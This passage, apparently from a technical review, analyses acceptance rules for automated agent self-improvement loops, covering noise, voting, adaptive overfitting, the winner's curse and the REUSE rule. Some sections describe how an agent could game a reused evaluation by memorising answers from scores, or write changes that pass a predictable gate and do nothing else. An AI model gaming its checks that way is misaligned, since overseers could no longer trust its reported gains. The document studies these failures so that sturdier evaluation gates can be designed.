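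Suppose that every change helps or harms by exactly one standard error, and that the loop keeps any change that scores better. If the noise is normally distributed, $s$ is 0.84 and $f$ is 0.16, a ratio of about 5. When one proposal in ten is helpful, the ratio must exceed 9 for the loop to make progress, so this loop increases the error on average. Using four times as many test items halves the standard error, which gives $s = 0.98$ and $f = 0.02$, a ratio of 43.

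A stricter acceptance rule can also help without more data, but it rejects some good changes. *ScienceClaw* (2026), which tests agents that revise their own methods for scientific tasks, calculates the effect for a validation set of only two problems. Accepting any net gain lets through 17% of changes that have no effect, while requiring both problems to improve lets through 1%. For a change that improves each problem with probability 0.5 and harms it with probability 0.1, acceptance drops from 65% to 25%. The same formula gives 9% and 1% for a harmful change with those two probabilities swapped. With $q = 0.1$ and equal gains and harms, the loop then gets worse by an average of $0.016$ per trial under the lenient rule and improves by $0.016$ under the strict one, even though the strict rule rejects 75% of the good changes.

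A stricter acceptance rule doesn't always help. *TAME* (2026) compared several rules in simulation. The stricter ones all progressed more slowly than plain keep-if-better, and none gained more. With large edits on one of the three simulated tasks, some of the rules accepted nothing. *BRIDGE* (2026) found a clearer benefit from a stricter rule for updates to predictive models. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that a naive rule accepted were false improvements, compared with at most 1.7% for the stricter rule, and the average update accepted by the stricter rule brought 1.8 to 3.1 times the gain. But if gains and harms are of similar size, a loop is already well above break-even when three quarters of the changes it keeps are real improvements. A stricter rule is essential only when $q$ is low.

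Checks that rely on a language model's judgement can be much weaker than either. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), an automatic verifier for completed retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 invalid results and 16 of 92 correct ones, so $s = 0.83$ and $f = 0.39$. A loop with that verifier would need about a third of its proposals to be helpful. *ReFlect* (2026) tested nine ways of having models check answers to reasoning problems, and they passed 76% to 98% of the wrong answers. Even if such a check never rejected a right answer, at least 43% of proposals would need to be helpful. Autoresearch avoids this weakness because it runs the code and measures the result.

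A keep-if-better loop also reverts rejected changes instead of trying to repair them, so wrongly rejecting a good change wastes one trial but breaks nothing. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) shows when a check-and-repair step does more harm than good. Suppose 95% of steps are right, the check flags 80% of errors, and the agent repairs half of those. That fixes 2% of all steps. If the check also flags 10% of the correct steps, and the repair breaks 30% of those, it ruins 2.9% of all steps, and reliability drops.

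### Step accuracy and the length of a task

In each trial, the agent has to choose an idea, edit the code without breaking it, launch the run and read the result correctly. Therefore, $q$ depends partly on how well agents carry out long sequences of steps.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned $p^n$ around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If step accuracy is constant and the model never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ (here the chance of finishing the task) is

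$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, lets the model finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

They then tested whether step accuracy is constant. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best of those tested in this way, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Its accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on.

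One cause was the longer text. To look for another, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Very large models performed almost perfectly with a long, correct history, but they still got worse when it contained mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. Reasoning also let models complete far longer tasks in a single turn. GPT-5 handled 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, these figures correspond to step accuracies of 99.99% and 99.95%.

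Tests in 2026 support the claim that a model's past errors make later ones more likely, but also qualify it. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied whether the earlier parts of a model's answer were correct and found that errors there lowered later accuracy, separately from the effect of length. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) looked at small models that call software tools. When the transcript contained a failed call and its error message, the models wrote exactly that call on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from the presence of the failed text, which the models tended to copy. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the parts of a long task separately and found that extra text in the context disrupted keeping a running count far more than processing each item.

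A research loop's log is mostly rejected experiments, so reading it might lead an agent to retry failed ideas. The evidence for this is indirect, since a rejected experiment isn't a wrong answer and current agents reason before they act. Deleting the failures isn't clearly better, because the agent can also use the log to avoid repeating them. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) found that removing an error from the record does harm if its consequences remain in the environment. Autoresearch instead removes the bad change from the code and keeps the record.

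### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that error correction can let an unreliable model complete a very long task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

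MAKER gives every move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The call sees only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so earlier mistakes can't influence it. MAKER has no checker that knows the right move. It collects answers until one of them leads every other by $k$ votes. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

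$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly the model's own rate, taking a single answer per move would practically never get through a million moves without a mistake. Requiring the chosen answer to lead by two votes would solve the puzzle 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would solve it 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system made no errors.

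The formula assumes that errors on the same step are independent, but they were not entirely independent. One move, for example, took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, on the theory that both are signs of faulty reasoning. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on far more moves than they would have been if errors were independent.

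*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this kind of voting on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places. It takes far fewer moves than the first puzzle, but a few of them are hard. With a lead-by-three vote, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13, even though 13 pieces take only 195 moves. The model got the hard moves wrong more than half the time, and in that case voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If the right answer has a 40% chance, it wins a lead-by-three vote 23% of the time and a lead-by-ten vote 2% of the time. Letting the model work out several moves ahead, so that it could notice contradictions, raised the success rate at 13 pieces from zero to 76%.

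Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggle with different moves, which suggests mixing models. That helps less where models share their mistakes. For $N$ voters whose errors have an average correlation $\rho$, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average vote as

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1 + (N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

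As $N$ grows, this levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$ instead of falling to zero. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on numerical estimation questions. At that correlation, 30 models carry as much information as 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

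The same caution applies to the acceptance rule, since asking one model to judge a proposal five times, or five models once each, is much weaker than running five independent checks. Rerunning the training code with new random seeds is closer to independent, though any flaw in the evaluation set affects every rerun. MAKER also had the whole strategy in its prompt and a single right answer for each step, whereas a research loop has to find its own strategy. MAKER therefore shows that errors in carrying out a plan can be corrected almost without limit, but not how often an agent will have a good idea.

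### Half-lives of agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain model to real tasks. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, on 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, each rated by how long it takes a human. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length $T$, it should succeed 80% of the time on tasks a third as long, 90% at a seventh and 99% at a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute ones. The ratio of the shorter length to the longer is 0.25, compared with the 0.32 that the chain model predicts.

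Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the risk of failure can rise or fall as the task goes on, and found that the risk falls for every agent and falls even faster for humans. That persuaded Ord to withdraw the assumption of a constant rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord adds that the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability is deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

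Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data can't establish a falling risk, which would help agents complete long tasks. The long and short tasks in the data are different tasks, and they vary in difficulty. Even if each task has its own constant risk, the average risk appears to fall because agents fail the hard tasks early. This is the averaging effect that Schaeffer and colleagues found. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant risk and fitted the kind of curve Hamilton used, the shape value was 0.53, where 1 means constant risk. That is close to the value of about 0.6 that Ord had reported for real agents.

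Zhao also tested whether a step gets harder when the task around it gets longer. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of 24 or 48 small calculations, with the same first 24 in both versions. It got all of those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and in 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first half of a task when the task was twice as long. These results contradict the assumption behind $p^n$ that $p$ stays the same as $n$ grows.

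Agents can also recover from errors, which the simple chain rules out. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 56.8% of later ones, and from 76.0% if the later error was the same type. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning without an outside signal. A failed run or a worse score is such a signal.

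All this favours loops that make small changes and check each one. Suppose a change has ten parts and the agent gets each right with probability 0.8. If the loop tests only the whole change, the agent has to write 93 parts on average to get all ten right in one attempt. If it tests each part, the agent writes 12.5. Zhao's experiment suggests a further benefit, because restarting the model at step 25 from a correct intermediate value brought its failure rate back to that of a short task. But some improvements can't be divided this way. Half of a new architecture may score worse than the old one, so a loop that keeps only changes that improve the score would reject it.

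### What no acceptance rule can guarantee

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic acceptance rule can have $s = 1$ and $f = 0$ for all possible programs.

The proof defines a program's true score as 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. Suppose an automatic gate always reaches a decision and accepts exactly the real improvements. Let the current program score 0, and let the proposed program run a copy of the gate on itself, then output 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. The gate is wrong either way, because the proposed program is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such a self-referring program exists.

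Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to gates that use randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome proposal harder to write, but the proposal still exists. Either guarantee is easy to get alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. A gate that requires a mathematical proof of improvement is equally safe and more useful, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

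The guarantees hold again, relative to a limited score, if every program must finish within a fixed time and the agent makes a fixed number of proposals. The gate can then run them all. The self-referring program no longer works, because running the gate inside itself would exceed the time limit.

But a perfect gate for the limited score can still accept updates that leave the program able to solve fewer tasks. Moser and colleagues show this with a series of programs. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly for any to count toward the score. Each update raises the score by making the program solve one more task quickly, but the program also stops solving another.

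| Updates kept | Right within the time limit (measured score) | Right but too slow | Wrong | Right in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Every update raises the measured score by one and lowers the true score by one. The gate therefore has $f = 0$ when judged by the measured score, even though it has kept every change that lowered the true score. So the condition for progress has to use values of $s$ and $f$ based on the true error, which the loop can't measure.

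The impossibility theorem matters little for ordinary loops. They have time limits and finite numbers of proposals, and their rule only has to be right often enough, not about every conceivable program. The theorem shows that every gate has a proposal that defeats it, but doesn't estimate how often an agent would come up with one. The theorem becomes more relevant if the agent can read or predict the gate, because the agent can then write changes that pass the gate and do nothing else.

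The falling true score is closer to everyday practice, since it requires neither self-reference nor intent to cheat. Moser and colleagues built their example to be as bad as possible, and real changes that help on the short test will often help on the long one too. But Karpathy's five-minute limit allows the same failure, because the loop will choose a recipe that learns quickly at first and then stalls over a slower one that would do better after a day of training. Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short limit for speed and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger one. For autoresearch, this would mean training the current best recipe for much longer and comparing it with the original.

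## What happens when one evaluation set is reused

A simple lookup table can also defeat a fixed test, without the contrived self-reference used in the computability proofs. Suppose an evaluation set has 200 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers were chosen by coin toss. The table holds one answer for each question, plus a default for any question it doesn't contain. In each trial, the agent flips the next answer in the table, and the loop keeps the flip only if the number of mistakes falls. This corrects the answer if it was wrong and restores it if it was right, so each trial settles one question for good. The measured error therefore reaches zero in at most 200 trials, or $n$ trials for $n$ questions. At 12 trials an hour, 200 trials take less than 17 hours.

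The answers to new questions are also coin tosses, so the true error stays at 50% throughout the run. The table starts with about 100 mistakes, so the log lists about 100 improvements. All of them are false keeps, and the overstatement is about 50 percentage points.

An agent can learn the answers from its scores, one per trial, without editing the evaluator or reading the answer key, so making the evaluator read-only wouldn't prevent this. A research agent normally edits training code, but it can put a table of answers in that code, and agents have memorised answers in practice. Rerunning the program wouldn't expose the problem, because the table gives the same score every time. Even without memorising, any loop that keeps what scores best will slowly fit the particular questions in the set, because it tends to keep changes that happen to suit them.

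### How quickly scores reveal the answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions. The organiser publishes the test questions but withholds the labels. Contestants submit a list of predicted labels, see their score on a public leaderboard, and try again. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit $k$ random lists of yes-or-no answers.
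2. Keep the lists that scored no worse than chance.
3. For each question, take a majority vote of the lists that remain.

A random list of $n$ answers typically misses a score of exactly 50% by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The lists that scored better than chance therefore agree with the hidden labels slightly more often than a coin would, by about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$ on average, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that with probability at least 2/3 the vote's measured error is at most

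$$\frac{1}{2} - c\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

for some constant $c > 0$. If the labels are random, the true error is still one half. While $k$ is well below $n$, a normal approximation puts $c$ at about 0.22, so 400 submissions against 4,000 labels bring the measured error down to about 43%. The best single list of the 400 would score just under 48%, which means that combining the lists triples the overstatement.

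The combined list is so far off because it depends on the earlier scores. If the researchers had fixed all $k$ programs before seeing any score, the largest gap between measured and true error would grow only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, and thousands of programs could share one test set with little difficulty. When each program can depend on the scores of earlier ones, the gap can grow as $\sqrt{k/n}$. To keep this worst-case gap constant, a loop that runs ten times as many trials needs ten times as many examples.

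Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) reached the same conclusion for data analysis in general in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. They consider an analyst who asks for the average of one function after another over a data set. If the analyst always gets the exact average, the number of questions they can safely ask is only proportional to the number of examples. With about that many questions, all chosen in advance, the analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole data set and then construct one more function whose average on the data is far from its average in the underlying population.

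These results describe what an adversary could do, but real contestants overfit much less. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a competition on predicting the quality of photographs, whose public leaderboard used 3,600 labels, and found little overfitting. But those teams averaged about nine submissions each, whereas an autoresearch loop can send hundreds of related programs to the same evaluation set in a weekend, each building on the best so far.

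### Telling the agent less

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder mechanism, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by more than a fixed margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the contestant can't tell how close the submission came. In the lookup-table example, one flip changes the score by half a point, so a margin of one point would hide the effect of flipping any one answer. An agent that flipped three answers at once would still beat that margin about one time in eight at the start, so the margin has to be larger to offer real protection.

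To test the Ladder, Blum and Hardt ran the random-list attack with 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. On the other 8,000, the final list was wrong about half the time, as expected. The ordinary leaderboard showed a much lower error, and the gap widened quickly with the number of submissions. Under the Ladder the gap stayed small, even with the attack adapted to work better against it. Each new best score makes the next one harder to find by chance, so a random search gets only about $\log k$ new best scores out of $k$ submissions.

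Their proof counts the possible histories of released scores. Each released score is lower than the last by at least the margin, so there can't be many of them, and a short record of their values and timing determines everything the contestant has learned. This limits the number of possible histories, and the evaluation set only has to be accurate for the programs that appear in them. The displayed score is therefore off by at most a constant times $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. This bound grows very slowly with $k$, but it's weak for small sets. For 400 submissions and 4,000 labels, the theorem guarantees accuracy only to within 20 points or more, although the Ladder did much better than that in the experiment.

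Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state the counting argument in general form in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories. A test that would mislead with probability $\beta$ for any one history fixed in advance therefore misleads with probability at most $2^b\beta$ for the history that actually occurs.

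The table applies the argument to a loop with 100 trials and an evaluation set of 10,000 questions, to show how much the feedback matters. Its last column gives the largest gap between the final program's measured and true error, at 95% confidence.

| What the agent learns from the evaluation set | Possible histories | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the run ends | 1 | 1.4 points |
| Which trials the loop kept, if it kept ten | 17 trillion | 4.1 points |
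| The exact score of every trial | $10^{400}$ | 21.5 points |

Going from one possible history to 17 trillion only triples the uncertainty, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of histories. Showing the agent every exact score makes the uncertainty five times larger still. Karpathy's version belongs in the last row, since the agent reads and logs every score. But hiding the scores would keep the agent from seeing which changes nearly worked, which is a useful hint about what to try next.

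Adding noise is another way to limit what the agent learns. Dwork and colleagues use differential privacy, a standard under which replacing any one example barely changes the probability of any output. An agent can then learn how well a program does overall but hardly anything about a single test question, which it would need to build the lookup table. In their 2014 paper, they show that adding a small random error to each answer raises the number of safe queries from roughly $n$ to roughly $n^2$. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do much better in general.

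The 2015 paper adds a practical scheme called Thresholdout. The analyst proposes a function, and the algorithm compares its averages on the training data and on a holdout set. If the averages are close, the analyst learns only that. If they differ, the analyst gets the holdout average with noise added. Dwork and colleagues show that the number of functions the holdout set can check grows exponentially with its size $n$, provided the analyst overfits no more than about $n^2$ times.

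### The winner's curse

For an ordinary agent, which isn't trying to extract labels, the more practical question is how much a loop overstates its gains when it keeps whatever scores best. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measures this for language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model writes four new versions, and the loop scores them on a small evaluation set. The greedy rule then keeps the best one if it beats the current version.

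The paper's model treats each measured gain as the sum of a true gain, an error that all four candidates share (because they face the same questions and the same current version), and an error of the candidate's own. Picking the highest score favours candidates that are better and candidates that were lucky. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true gains and $e$ that of the candidates' own errors. The share of the winner's apparent lead that is real is then

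$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

Suppose $s$ is 2 points and $e$ is 4 points. The highest-scoring of four candidates will score about 4.6 points above the average candidate, but only a fifth of that lead, about 0.9 points, is real. The shared error averages out to zero on a fresh evaluation set, so the gain measured on the original set is 3.7 points too high on average.

The bias gets worse when most proposals do harm, because the loop keeps only the ones that appear to help. For example, a change that makes a program 3 points worse, measured with a standard error of 3 points, scores better than the current version 16% of the time. In those cases the measured gain averages 1.6 points, which overstates the true effect by 4.6 points.

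To test the model, the researchers took every candidate from a set of runs and also scored it on 600 held-out questions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version, depending on the language model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 13.5 points. With 16 questions in the evaluation set, between 1% and 51% of the winner's apparent lead was real, and the model predicted this share well.

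In a separate set of ordinary runs, the loop kept 72 changes in its first generation, before any reuse. With 16 questions, these were overstated by 9.1 points on average, compared with a prediction of 9.0. With 64 questions, the figures were 3.2 and 3.8. Some individual predictions were much less accurate. For Banking77 with 16 questions, the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction was 7.0.

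The researchers pre-registered the main experiment, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing beforehand. It covered four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds each. The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the evaluation set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. This gap differs slightly from the overstatement, because the starting instruction can also score too high or too low on a small set. On Banking77 with 16 questions, scores rose by 12.5 points during the run while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

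A larger evaluation set didn't always produce a better program. On TREC, going from 16 to 256 questions raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for one model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for another. On GSM8K, no gain exceeded about 3 points at any size. The researchers also examined GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser that keeps many candidates instead of one. With 16 questions, its measured gain was 38.8 points on TREC, of which 19.2 were real, and 18.8 points on Banking77, of which 1.2 were real. Larger sets made the measured gains far more accurate but did not improve the final prompts, partly because small sets let GEPA test many more candidates within the same budget.

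Reuse can also make a loop less likely to replace its current version. If luck inflated that version's score, later candidates have to beat the score without necessarily having the same luck. The paper calls this lock-in. The results are consistent with it, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. With 16 questions, changes that replaced an earlier winner were overstated by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 that the model predicts for a fresh set. Drawing new questions for every generation would remove the effect, but in the one setting where the researchers tried it, with three seeds, the final gain was no higher.

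The researchers audited the reported gain by scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. The audit took a tenth as many evaluations as the run itself. It removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring gains of a few points reliably would take several hundred questions.

### Stricter rules over whole runs

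When the average proposal does harm, the model recommends a stricter rule than the greedy one. If candidates' errors are independent and the average proposal changes accuracy by $\mu$, the best rule for a single decision is to require a measured gain of more than

$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

If $s$ and $e$ stay the same and the average proposal loses 2 points, the loop should keep only changes that score at least 8 points better. The greedy rule is best only if $\mu$ is zero.

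In the pre-registered runs, none of the stricter rules reliably beat the greedy rule. One used the model's formula with values from earlier pilot runs and ended 2.1 points lower on average with 16 questions. Another chose a candidate on one half of the questions and confirmed it on the other, and ended 1.6 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. A conventional significance test at the 5% level did clearly worse on TREC, where its held-out gains for the two models were 7.4 and 12.3 points lower.

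Much of that loss comes from the small sample size. The test counts only the questions on which the two versions differ, and treats each as a coin toss if neither version is better. Under that assumption, four wins and no losses have a probability of 1/16, which is above the 5% threshold, so a candidate needs at least five wins, a gain of 31 percentage points on a set of 16 questions. Few rewrites after the first are that good, so the rule mostly preserves the starting instruction.

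### REUSE

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a stricter rule for reused evaluation sets, called REUSE, which combines a significance test with the counting argument. The agent can use any amount of separate development data, but it never sees a score from the evaluation set and learns only which candidate, if any, the loop kept in each round.

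Suppose the loop tests $K$ candidates per round and has kept $p$ changes before round $t$. Those keeps could have happened in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, with $K$ possible winners each time, which gives $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. Once the development data and the agent's random choices are fixed, each history determines the next candidates without any further reference to the evaluation set. Every comparison in every history is therefore an ordinary, valid test, and the remaining task is to divide the permitted error among them. If $\alpha$ is the total probability of ever keeping a change that isn't an improvement, each comparison gets

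$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

These shares add up to no more than $\alpha$ over all rounds and histories, so with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change the loop keeps is a real improvement, however the agent adapts. The guarantee requires an evaluation set drawn at random from the cases the system is meant to handle, and it fails if the agent can learn about that set from anything outside these histories.

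The shares become tiny very quickly. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates per round, a comparison in the first round gets about 0.0016. In round 100, after three keeps, it gets about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, which is four trillion times smaller. But the smallest gain that the rule can reliably detect depends only on the logarithm of this number:

$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}$$

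Here $d$ is the share of cases on which the new and old programs give different results. If $d$ is 5%, the smallest detectable gain on 2,000 examples is 1.9 points in the first round and 4.3 points in round 100. With 10,000 examples, these figures fall to 0.8 and 1.9 points. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the smallest detectable gain, so detecting gains of a tenth of a point would take millions of examples.

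Sun and colleagues tested the rule on Covertype, a public data set for predicting forest types, reduced to a yes-or-no question about one type. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter language model proposed up to eight changes to a conventional machine learning pipeline. They ran each rule with 30 seeds at each of two evaluation set sizes, 2,000 and 10,000 examples. They counted a kept change as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 held-out examples.

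| Acceptance rule | Held-out gain, 2,000 examples | Keeps per run | False keeps | Held-out gain, 10,000 examples | Keeps per run | False keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, best of eight | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 19% | 7.19 points | 14.2 | 17% |
| Elite (population search) | 6.72 | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.85 | 13.7 | 14% |
| Significance test at 5% for each change | 6.45 | 6.4 | 2% | 7.23 | 8.1 | 1% |
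| 5% divided evenly over all comparisons | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0% | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0% |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0% | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0% |

REUSE made no false keeps, compared with as many as 20.7% for the other rules. Its final programs were about as good as the best of the others. With 2,000 examples, it overstated its final gain by 0.05 points, compared with 0.43 for the greedy rule.

The experiment supports strict testing in general more strongly than it supports counting histories. The rule that divides the 5% evenly over all 1,600 comparisons also made no false keeps, even though it ignores how later proposals depend on earlier results. With 2,000 examples, REUSE's advantage over that rule was that it still accepted enough changes to reach a good program. REUSE made no false keeps in a total of about 96 changes with 2,000 examples, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

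### Why strictness was cheaper on Covertype

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Neither found that a stricter rule produced a clearly better final program than the greedy rule. On Covertype, nearly a fifth of the greedy loop's keeps were false, yet it finished level with REUSE. This is probably because a seriously harmful change seldom scores well by chance, so false keeps tend to do little damage. Lock-in may also help, because a lucky score makes the next false keep less likely.

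Strict rules give up more improvement in some studies than in others, and much of the difference comes from the size of the evaluation set. With 16 questions and four candidates per round, REUSE would need ten wins and no losses to keep anything in its first round, an apparent gain of 63 points. This assumes that half of each share goes to the significance test and the rest to estimating the total gain. With thousands of examples, the same rule can detect gains of a point or two. On the same task, the even division in the table finished 4.7 points behind the greedy rule with 2,000 examples and 0.3 points behind with 10,000.

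The tasks also differ. Rewriting an instruction tends to bring one large early gain followed by mostly harmful proposals, and a strict rule on a small evaluation set can miss that gain. On Covertype, REUSE reached nearly the full improvement by keeping only three to six changes, so most of the improvement must have come from a few changes large enough to detect. REUSE would work much less well on a task that improves through many tiny gains. Neither study tested its rules on an agent that edits model-training code.

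On this evidence, the greedy rule with a moderately large evaluation set is therefore hard to beat if the loop's only purpose is to produce a good program. A strict rule is more useful if somebody will rely on the log, for example to decide which changes to carry over to a larger model. It also leaves a quarter to a half as many changes to review.

### Rules based on run-to-run noise

In autoresearch on language models, the evaluation set is large but training is random, so most acceptance rules are designed mainly to deal with run-to-run noise. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that propose and run experiments in parallel, all building on one shared best program. Wrongly keeping a change is harmful because every agent then compares its work against a misleading score, a problem the paper calls "champion pollution".

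The loop compares each gain with $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise. If the gain exceeds $2\sigma$, the changed program becomes the new best. If the gain is smaller, the loop runs the program again with another seed and keeps the change only if both runs beat the current best score. It rejects a change that scores no better without a second run.

The loop estimates $\sigma$ from these second runs, so it spends no extra experiments on calibration. Once it has at least three pairs of scores from identical code, it computes

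$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two scores in pair $i$ and $m$ is the number of pairs. It fixes the value after five pairs, so that later results can't change the standard for earlier decisions. Until it has an estimate, it uses a cautious default. In a separate check on Karpathy's task, Gao and colleagues reran five configurations and found a $\sigma$ of about 0.0007 bits per byte.

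The second run helps less than one might expect. Suppose a change has no effect and the current best score came from a single run with ordinary luck. Plain keep-if-better accepts the change half the time. Under the two-run rule, the change has to beat the old score twice, and among three runs of equally good code, the old one is the worst a third of the time. The rule also accepts a change if the first run alone clears $2\sigma$, which brings the total to about 35% of useless changes. If the current best score was lucky by one $\sigma$, the figure falls to about 3%, compared with 16% for plain keep-if-better. Rerunning the current best program along with the new one would make the comparison fairer, because it would no longer depend on one old score.

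Such borderline cases are common late in a run. In one experiment that started from an already improved program, the team kept seven changes that together lowered the score by 0.0047, an average of 0.0007 each. That is about one $\sigma$, so most of the seven probably needed the second run. Gao and colleagues list one of the seven as a recalibration of the starting program's score, not a code change.

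*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* does its reruns only at the end of the search. Its agent trains controllers for two simulated spacecraft manoeuvres. The checking procedure accepts a configuration only if its average over ten fresh seeds beats the original baseline by at least two standard deviations of the baseline's noise. In the docking task, the spacecraft must also stay out of a forbidden zone around the target in every rerun.

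Both results passed easily. In the rendezvous task, the baseline finished 4.04 metres from the target on average, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres across seeds, and the accepted controller finished 0.101 metres away. But the reruns changed which configuration ranked best in both tasks. In the docking task, where lower scores are better, the best single run scored 0.33. Over ten fresh seeds, the same configuration averaged 0.61, while a wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less, so the procedure chose the wider network. This is another case of the winner's curse, because the best single run owed part of its score to a lucky training seed.

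The procedure also tests each of the agent's edits by undoing it alone. In the rendezvous task, undoing any one of four of the nine edits made no detectable difference, but undoing all four together raised the error from 0.101 to 0.192 metres. A loop that dropped every apparently useless change one at a time could therefore lose real gains.

The final check compares the result with the original baseline, so it confirms the total gain, which is usually what a user needs, but not the gain from each step. It also accounts only for luck in training, because fresh seeds change how a controller trains but the score still comes from a fixed set of 128 starting positions.

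## Experiments in which the measured error came close to zero

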